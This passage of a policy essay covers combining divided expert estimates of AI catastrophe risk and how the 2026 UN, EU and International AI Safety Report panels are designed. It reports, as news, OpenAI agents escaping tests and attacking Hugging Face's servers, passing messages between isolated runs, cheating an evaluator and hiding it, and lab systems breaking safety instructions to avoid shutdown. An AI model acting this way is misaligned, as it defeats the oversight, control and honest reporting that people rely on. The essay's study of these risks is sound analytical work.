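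This reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Yet some sceptics found their own low estimates worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how common either view is. But it suggests that a government shouldn't expect a few more meetings to produce agreement. Events may change experts' minds more than arguments do. Among experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% in less than a year. Asking the 22 again would be worthwhile now that AI agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's servers.

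### Causes and forecasts more than morals

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether such stubborn disagreement comes from different values. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. Using language models, they split guests' statements about AI into separate premises, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the first premises on which they differed.

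On existential risk, 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts, and only 11% about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could restrain one that fails. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep improving and modifying themselves, and that a failure would leave no second chance.

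Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and people may not reveal their values in a technical interview. The models also sorted the arguments, though two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 they checked. But the adversarial collaboration supported the same conclusion, and it lasted months, so hidden moral differences could have emerged.

This is fairly good news for governments, because research can sometimes settle a dispute about causes. But even when experts are all horrified by the prospect of extinction, a minister still has to decide how much to spend on avoiding it.

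### How to turn two camps into one number

Officials often ask for a single figure, and whoever supplies it must choose how to combine the estimates. Here are four ways to combine the final medians from the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%. The last two rows use a hypothetical group of 22 people who each give their own camp's median.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 10% |
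| Geometric mean of the odds | About 1.7% |
| Median of 12 concerned people and 10 sceptics | 20% |
| Median of 10 concerned people and 12 sceptics | 0.12% |

The second rule converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which gives 0.25 and 0.0012. The square root of their product is odds of about 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

The arithmetic mean suits an official who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which. Giving equal weight to estimates of 20% and 0.12% produces a risk of about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both camps are making rough guesses at the same quantity and could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

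The two rules also handle new evidence differently. Suppose everyone agrees that a discovery is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. It multiplies each camp's odds by four, so their estimates become 50% and 0.48%. The geometric mean of the odds rises fourfold whether the official combines the estimates before or after the discovery. The arithmetic mean is 25% if the camps update first and the official then averages their estimates, but 31% if the official averages first and then updates. To get 31% both ways, the official would have to give the concerned camp more weight for having better predicted the discovery.

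Geometric averaging also has a serious weakness. If one person answers 0%, the group's average is zero no matter how many others disagree, and if one person answers 0% and another answers 100%, the average is undefined. The AI Impacts survey received both answers.

A median limits the effect of such extremes, but it depends heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% for an audience at Harvard, compared with 5% for the researchers who answered nearly the same question for AI Impacts. The gap is probably in large part because people worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

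None of these rules is always right, so a panel should choose one before it sees the estimates and publish the individual answers too. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, the arithmetic mean justifies it and the geometric mean doesn't. An official who saw only one of them wouldn't know that the result depended on the choice of formula.

Asking chatbots won't resolve disagreement among experts. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models often mentioned surveys or experts in their explanations, so they were probably repeating a blend of what people had written. A minister who consulted several models might wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

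### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Governments can also give more weight to the experts who judge uncertainty best. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out the standard method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer the government's questions along with about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't.

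For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. Cooke measures how far an expert strays from this pattern with

D = Σ s × ln(s/p)

where s is the share of true answers that fell in each band and p is the share that should have. A standard statistical test then turns D into an accuracy score, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck.

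In an invented example, two experts each answer ten test questions. The first has one true answer below the low figure, four in the lower middle band, five in the upper middle band and none above the high figure, for an accuracy score of 0.68. The second is overconfident, with three true answers below the low figure, two in each middle band and three above the high figure, and scores 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and ignores anyone whose accuracy is too poor. If both experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would get several hundred times as much weight as the second.

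In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the method. They set the weights with some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. On a measure that combined accuracy with narrow ranges, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The benefit came from narrower ranges, since accuracy alone was slightly worse. However, Cooke was assessing his own method, and the decision analyst Robert Clemen had argued in 2008 that its advantage was much less clear on questions not used to set the weights.

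The method has proved useful where models are incomplete. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used it with 22 specialists to estimate how much ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, which the climate panel had struggled to do in 2007. If emissions stayed high, the 90% range of the weighted estimate for total sea-level rise by 2100 extended beyond two metres.

Ice specialists can be tested on how much ice a sheet lost in a given year. There are no past AI catastrophes to test AI experts on, and short-term questions about AI may test the wrong skill. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the 2022 tournament's short-run questions, so weighting the two groups by their scores on those questions would do little to settle which was right about extinction.

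Cooke's method could still help with narrower AI questions, because a panel could test experts on a question similar to the one it wants answered. For example, before a trial of how much AI helps novice hackers is published, the panel could ask experts to predict the results. It could then give more weight to the experts who predicted best when they estimate how much the next model will help such hackers.

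### Telling honest dissent from manufactured doubt

All this assumes that the experts believe what they say. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes people who had an interest in keeping a dispute alive, including a tobacco company that wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The heads of American tobacco companies had met in December 1953, after experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, and hired a public relations firm. They set up a committee that paid for research and publicised whatever made the link look uncertain.

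Some of the same people later turned to other subjects. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds give away $45 million for medical research. He then helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which attacked the evidence for man-made climate change. Much of the tobacco-funded research was sound work on other causes of disease, so an official could not have spotted the strategy by checking the science.

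These questions work better:

1. What evidence would change this person's mind, and have they changed it before?
2. When somebody answers an objection, do they respond to the answer or just repeat the objection elsewhere?
3. Do they demand the same standard of proof for claims that suit them?
4. Who pays for the work, and did they say so before anyone asked?
5. Do their organisation's private documents match what it says in public?

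Honest people sometimes fail one of these tests, so an official should look for a pattern of failures. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration do well. They spent far longer on it than their opponents, said what would persuade them and admitted that their own figures were uncomfortable. Kapoor and Narayanan have published a list of their mistakes. By the same standard, an organisation that warns of catastrophe should be able to say what would reassure it.

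The last question probably matters most for frontier labs. Tobacco companies' own scientists accepted much of the evidence that the companies disputed in public, but outsiders learned this only when courts and whistleblowers released internal documents. A government could require labs to keep their internal risk assessments and show them to a regulator.

Tobacco and climate are imperfect comparisons, though, because in both cases companies and their allies were attacking a well-supported finding. There is no such finding on whether AI will escape human control, so most doubt about it can be explained without a conspiracy. A panel that treated every sceptic as a tobacco lobbyist would lose some of its most useful critics.

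### Four ways to report a split

Once a panel has decided whose disagreement to take seriously, it has to write it down.

| Form | What a minister might read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed text | "AI may pose serious risks, and experts disagree about their size." | Says little that anyone could act on |
| A range | "Estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 run from 0.12% to 20%." | Hides the reasons, and invites readers to pick the middle |
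| Named minority views | "Three members think the risk far higher, for these reasons." | Readers may drop the minority when they summarise |
| Rival accounts | "One group expects warning signs first and the other doesn't. This is what each expects to see by 2028." | Takes longer to write, and the evidence may not settle the matter |

American intelligence agencies have long recorded dissent in their joint assessments. In October 2002 most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, while the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in writing. The bureau was right, but the version the government published that month left out its dissent. An AI panel should therefore put minority views in the summary and forbid anyone to publish the summary without them.

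The middle of a range can also describe a future that almost nobody expects. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts this year how many countries and groups would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Of those who answered, 46% expected only a few and 54% expected dozens, with hardly anyone in between, so reporting "a moderate number" would misrepresent nearly all of them. The first group thought better models would keep needing ever more data and computing power, while the second expected breakthroughs to make such models cheap.

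Rival accounts are the best choice here, because a panel can name measurements that would help decide between them. It could track the cost of matching last year's best model. If that cost falls quickly, the second group's view becomes more likely, and a policy that relies on watching a few large companies will stop working. For the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, the panel could track the time between a model first showing a dangerous ability in tests and developers having a working safeguard. If that time keeps growing, LeCun's hope that safety will keep pace becomes less plausible.

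A panel shouldn't promise that such measures will settle the disagreement, since the best crux in the adversarial collaboration would have closed only a twentieth of the gap. But a government can use them to decide which of its policies to reconsider, and when.

### Acting before proof exists

If a government waits for experts to agree, it may act too late, but if it acts now, it may adopt precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

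As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, some policies are worth having whichever side is right. This spring the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI might cause a disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts and superforecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. If such a disaster ever happens, they put the chance of it happening by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. Making sure hospitals and power companies can keep running when their computers fail would be worthwhile even if AI never threatens humanity as a whole. Compulsory incident reports would also help under either view, because sceptics could learn from them whether the danger is growing, and worried experts could learn whether safeguards are working.

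Expensive measures are harder, but a government can sometimes prepare them without using them yet. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

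Some invented numbers show why preparation can appeal to both camps. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and suppose a pause would prevent it at a cost of 5% of L. Pausing today is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%, so the concerned group at 20% would do it and the sceptics at 0.12% would not. Now suppose that preparing to pause costs just 0.01% of L, and that half of all catastrophes would give enough warning to use the preparation. It is worthwhile if

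p × 0.5 × (L − 0.05L) > 0.0001L

or when p is above about 0.02%, which both camps accept.

False alarms could undo this agreement. If there were a 1% chance of pausing unnecessarily, the threshold would rise to about 0.13%, just enough to turn the sceptics against the plan. They therefore have good reason to help choose the warning signs. Governments should settle these signs before a crisis, when no company is about to lose money from a particular model.

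However, a minister who chooses to prepare is betting that the warning will come in time, and should say so openly rather than present preparation as a neutral compromise. With these numbers, a concerned expert would still rather pause today, because half of the catastrophes would come without enough warning.

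## How the AI assessment panels of 2026 are built

Three expert bodies now advise governments on advanced AI, and they differ widely in design. The International AI Safety Report began after a 2023 summit in Britain, and its chair picks the writers. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The EU's scientific panel has 60 members, who help the European Commission enforce the AI Act.

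| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Over 30 countries and international bodies nominate advisers | Candidates applied, and the secretary-general proposed 40 | Experts applied |
| Who appoints | The UK chose the chair, who chooses the writers | The General Assembly | The European Commission |
| Who may sit | Writers come mostly from universities and nonprofits | Experts from any sector, including AI companies | Experts independent of AI providers |
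| What evidence they can get | Existing research and reviewers' comments | Existing research and what companies disclose | Can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company |
| Who drafts | More than 30 writers | Members, with help from UN staff | Members |
| How they record disagreement | The report should explain it and can note dissent | "Broad consensus", with no named dissenters | Majority vote on alerts |
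| Who approves | The chair | The panel | The panel adopts an alert, and the Commission decides what to do |
| Who pays | The UK hosts the secretariat, with staff from Mila in Canada | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The EU |
| What the public sees | Contributors' names and employers | Members' names and backgrounds, and donors' names | Each member's declaration of interests |

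### A chair and his writers

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce the safety report after hosting the summit. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a permanent home for it. Some of the secretariat's staff work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February.

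Outside specialists read the early drafts of the 2026 edition. A full draft then went to government nominees, a group of senior advisers, about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. The report names its reviewers but does not show what each asked for.

Government nominees may give only technical feedback. The principles that the UK government published in February 2024 for the first editions give the chair the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. The 2026 edition describes much the same arrangement, in which the writing team has full discretion and the chair has ultimate responsibility.

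"Technical" can be interpreted broadly. Ireland's nominee told Silicon Republic, in *'The stakes are high'*, that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in early drafts of the 2025 edition, and that the team had changed later drafts. Whether a safety report should cover human rights is mostly a question about values. Ireland's objection probably improved the report, but a government with worse motives could influence it in the same way. The 2026 edition dropped several such subjects, including bias, privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

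Bengio is well known for believing that people could lose control of AI, so his final say over the report might worry a sceptic. The list of contributors offers some reassurance. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Thomas Dietterich, who criticised the AI Impacts survey. But an official can't assume that these people agree with everything in the report, because it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any contributor.

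The UK government's notice accompanying the principles, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), says the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views if efforts to agree fail. In practice the writers tend to describe disagreement in the wider field. The report's 2025 edition said that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

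The 2026 edition takes a similar approach to AI progress up to 2030. It says progress could slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. Listing these possibilities is much more useful than agreeing on a bland statement, because a minister can watch for data shortages or signs of automated research. But the summary doesn't give the number of experts who expect each outcome. Bengio and colleagues partly fill this gap with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

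### Forty experts and three months

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. In February 2026 the assembly approved the secretary-general's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from every UN region, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company.

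Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules while also writing a report. The members first met on 3 March and published their findings on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven subjects and cites 386 sources. Its most useful pages may be those that list what the panel could not conclude, because officials can use them to decide where to spend research money. Members could not say whether AI's help with individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or how well existing rules for AI work.

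The report shows signs of haste. A disclaimer says the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The report also describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which means much of that consultation was still to come.

Oweke says governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN agencies compete for donors and for control of AI policy, and governments wanted the panel to draw on several of them. But the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, now coordinates the secretariat, and the office's staff raise the panel's money. Staff from other agencies, such as UNESCO, also help. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content, which is good because whoever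 writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the final version.

### What critics found missing

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticisms within days of the report's release. They objected that the panel named its donors but did not disclose the amounts, the conditions, or who gave money and who gave help in kind. It also published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

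The missing declarations matter even if nobody has done anything wrong. Germany, for example, helps fund both the panel and LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. This may well be harmless, since the German government doesn't sell AI models, but the panel should disclose it so that readers don't have to piece it together from a donor list and a newspaper article.

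The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues complain that the report plays down disagreement. The disclaimer states that no member is expected to endorse every point, but doesn't identify the points members doubted. If 39 members agreed with one finding and 25 with another, a reader could not tell which had more support. The American biosecurity board published its vote of 12 to 6, so readers could see how divided its members were.

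Their criticism of the panel's priorities is less convincing. They say the report puts frontier AI and catastrophe first and covers everyday harms in less depth. But the summary's account of risks begins with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, deepfakes and chatbots linked to several deaths, and covers catastrophe later. Human rights and child safety have their own sections. Tucker and colleagues are right, though, that the panel doesn't explain how it chose or ranked its topics, so nobody can tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the interests of the panel's best-known members.

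They also overstate the panel's dependence on developers. One of their examples is an estimate of how quickly the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer. That estimate comes from METR, which is not a developer, although it often needs developers' permission to test their models.

They also fear that a report calling existing rules inadequate will encourage governments to improvise. In June an American export-control order made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days, and officials then reversed the order at their own discretion. The order came before the report, but it shows what regulation without a settled procedure looks like.

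In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI in the panel's report, which says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them. He compares it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU, and argues that it will make companies' responsibility harder to see. He acknowledges that a bullet point on page 38 of the report blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. But a government drafting a liability law is more likely to copy the definition, so the panel should probably fix it.

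Tucker and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Publish how the panel weighs evidence, chooses priorities and decides when members disagree.
2. Publish meeting summaries, the evidence that people submit and the panel's replies to reviewers.
3. Present rival views side by side, and say how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish members' interests and full details of funding, and set up a committee that can make members step aside.
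5. Pool donors' money, and separate the panel's scientific work from the UN's digital office.

The second proposal may make members less willing to admit doubts, since outsiders would read about them. Summaries that don't name speakers would reduce that problem. The other proposals have few drawbacks, though donors might give less if they couldn't choose what to fund. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors, has also funded the website that published the criticism. The article discloses both facts.

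### What the panel has done since July

The panel's next publication tested its rules on an ongoing dispute. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which covers the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. According to its summary, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. No human directed the individual steps.

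The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it makes no recommendations. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), first gives the explanation that Kapoor and Narayanan would favour, that OpenAI neglected basic security. It then describes a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It is fair to introduce both readings of the event, but the release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is more than one incident can show. More people will read the release than the brief, so the panel should be just as careful with it.

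The release said that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. This answered one of the Umeå group's questions, though the release didn't mention the group. It also said nothing about members' interests. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel would have been in a stronger position if it had disclosed these ties first, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

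A brief in November covered how countries can build their ability to use AI. Its main finding, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is that a country can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. AI tools for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented gains. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

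### The EU's panel and its forum

The EU's panel has a more practical job than the other two. On 1 June, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members, who serve two-year terms. They advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on questions such as how to test general-purpose models and which ones pose risks to the whole EU. The AI Act requires members to declare their interests publicly and to be independent of every AI provider, which would have excluded the four technology company employees on the UN panel.

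The panel has two formal powers. If members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which needs a simple majority. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, which needs the support of a third of the members. If everyone votes, an alert therefore takes 31 experts and a request takes 20.

Inductive risk is a good reason for the difference. An unnecessary request takes up some of a company's staff time, while a mistaken alert could damage its business. But 20 is still a lot of people to persuade before seeing any evidence. Suppose five members specialise in biology and notice something worrying in a model's published test results. They would need 15 colleagues from other fields to support a request, and those colleagues might reasonably want to see the requested information first.

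Neither power lets the panel act alone, because the Commission can turn down a request or decide that an alert needs no response. The panel is only six months old, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August, so the rules are a better guide to the panel than its record.

Companies have a place in a separate body, the Advisory Forum. Its 174 members come from industry (including small companies and startups), universities and civil society. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the standards organisations. The forum advises on standards and on practical problems with the law, but it can't issue alerts.

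This keeps commercial interests away from the scientific panel without excluding them entirely. However, the forum is so large that one round of three-minute comments from every member would take almost nine hours. Small working groups will have to do most of the work, and a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting will find it easier to take part than a charity will.

### Whether governments should approve the text

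None of the three bodies needs governments to approve its findings. At the UN, this was a deliberate and disputed choice. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a bigger role in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed anything that would allow political influence.

Government approval made the climate panel's summaries harder for governments to disown, but it also let delegates cut passages about their own governments' conduct. On AI, the American government most needs persuading. The United States voted against the UN panel and is not on the safety report's list of nominating countries, which includes China. American scientists contribute to both, but their government has accepted neither body's conclusions. An AI panel that needed American approval might get the American government's attention, but it might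 also have to leave out anything critical of American companies.

Before the UN settled the design of its panel, Morse, Trager and Lall at Oxford proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). An expert committee would write the report, and a council of 40 governments would approve it. Any government could record its disagreement in a footnote, but changing the experts' words would take a two-thirds majority.

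The difference from a rule that everyone must agree is large. As an invented example, suppose each of the 40 governments has a 5% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

If one objection were enough, the sentence would probably be changed or removed. Under the Oxford rule, 27 governments would have to vote to change it, so a country that disliked a finding about its own conduct would need 26 others to vote with it.

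But approving the whole report would also take two-thirds, so 14 governments could block it, or threaten to unless the experts softened a few passages. That gives them more power than the rule on amendments suggests. The proposal partly deals with this by having smaller working groups publish draft findings before any government votes. A blocked report would be embarrassing, but most of its evidence would already be public.

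The footnotes are the best part of the idea because they would show which government objected to what, without removing anything. The safety report relies on gentler encouragement. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice, governments' nominees are expected to share and promote the findings at home. This gives each country someone who knows the report well, though it doesn't commit the government to anything.

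### How fast a panel should work

A slow report on AI describes systems that people have stopped using. The UN panel cites research which found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, a report will understate the length by a factor of

2^(age of the evidence ÷ doubling time)

The factor is between 1.3 and 1.7 for evidence that is three months old, and between 3.3 and 8 for evidence that is a year old. After six years, roughly the length of a climate panel cycle, it would be more than 1,000.

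Parts of both reports soon became outdated. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By that spring, METR had put the figure at 3.1 hours, apparently using a similar standard of reliability. On 1 July, the UN panel described AI systems breaking safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into another company's servers.

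The case for a slow process is that reviewers need time to find mistakes. The climate panel's false claim about Himalayan glaciers did lasting damage, and it got through a process that was much longer than the UN AI panel's. A panel that publishes every few weeks will make more errors, and opponents will quote them for years.

The choice is easier if a panel treats different kinds of claims differently. A description of an incident or of a new model's abilities goes out of date quickly and is fairly easy to correct. A conclusion about whether people can keep control of AI affects far more decisions and deserves long review. The UN panel's combination of annual reports and shorter briefs suits this approach well. But Oweke notes that the briefs get less scrutiny, and the panel used its first one for perhaps the most disputed subject in the field. The panel did label the brief "advance unedited"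 and promise to keep earlier versions online, so readers will be able to see what it changes.

### One report or several

The UN panel may discuss anything about AI outside the military, and this breadth has advantages. Its report describes machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak. One system translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and, in text telling patients what they had received, changed intravenous antibiotics to intravenous insecticides. A panel that studied only the dangers of the most capable models would probably never have examined these errors.

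But the panel's forty members cover seven subjects, which leaves only about six people for each, and they all have other jobs. The panel also excludes the misuse of biology and chemistry where it concerns the military, which is an awkward line to draw because the same model could help a terrorist or an army.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that no single body could do everything. They thought the UN was best placed to produce a broad report that countries worldwide would regard as legitimate, while an independent group of scientists could study the risks of advanced AI in more depth. Governments have ended up with roughly this arrangement. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the safety report partly so that it would complement the UN's report.

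Several reports can also expose one another's mistakes, as long as different people write them. But the two international bodies overlap. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel also cites the safety report for some of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma". By Goldman's reasoning, a minister who reads the same warning in both should not count it twice.

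The strongest objection to having several reports is that politicians can choose the one they like. A government that opposes regulation could quote the least alarming report and say that the science is unsettled. That danger is real, but merging the reports would only move the argument inside one panel, where outsiders would find it harder to follow. The bodies could instead publish a short joint note each year explaining where and why their conclusions differ. It would also help if each body had a different chair.

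### Whether to demand evidence or ask for it

Only the EU's panel can start a process that forces a company to hand over information. The other two rely more on companies' cooperation. When the UN's panel wrote its brief on the Hugging Face attack, the most important AI incident of the year, it would have known much less if OpenAI had disclosed nothing and kept METR out.

There is still a serious case for requesting information from companies rather than compelling them to provide it. A company that expects a regulator to use its answers will have lawyers write them and will answer only the question asked. Engineers may speak more freely to scientists who can't punish their employer. Morse and colleagues suggest that companies would share more through regular meetings. Information obtained under legal powers is also often confidential, so a panel might learn something important and be unable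 to publish it.

Voluntary cooperation works least well when a company has a lot to hide, which is when a government most needs the information. A panel could combine voluntary requests with compulsion by asking first and publishing a list of what each company refused to provide. A regulator could then decide whether to demand the missing information. The UN panel could publish such a list today without new powers, and companies would have to explain their refusals to customers and the press.

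The EU's power also has a gap. Like the access that companies promise under its code of practice, it may cover only models on the European market, and not those that a lab uses only internally.

### Where to put the companies

The three bodies also give industry different roles. Company employees can be full members of the UN panel. They review drafts of the safety report but don't write it. In the EU, they sit in the forum but are barred from the scientific panel.

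The best reason to give industry experts seats on a panel is that members hear the whole discussion, while witnesses only answer the questions that members know to ask. An engineer on the panel can point out that a test doesn't measure what the other members think it does before that mistake shapes a chapter. The United Nations University (2025), whose staff now help the UN panel with drafting, recommended that scientific panels use private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest.

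However, company employees may bring a panel less inside knowledge than expected. They usually have to keep their company's secrets, so they can't tell the panel about an unreleased model. Oweke notes that some of the companies employing panel members have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. An employee in that position may stay quiet when a colleague on the panel says something wrong but flattering about the company. When a panel writes by consensus, one persistent member can get a sentence softened, even though four members out of 40 could never win a vote on their own.

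Morse and colleagues would bar current company and government employees from the committee that writes the main report, but former employees could serve on it. Each working group of 15 to 20 could include up to three people with industry ties. Companies and civil society groups would each have an advisory council, which could comment on drafts and add a footnote if all its members agreed.

This is the best of the available designs for a report like the UN's, though the panel would lose four experienced members. The UN system already has another place for executives. Common Dreams reports that the UN's telecommunications agency has set up a commission on AI, co-chaired by the chief executive of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda, with Amazon's chief executive among the members. If the UN panel keeps its four company employees until their terms end in 2029, it should publish what they own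 and who pays them, and have them leave the room when the others settle the wording on their employers' models.
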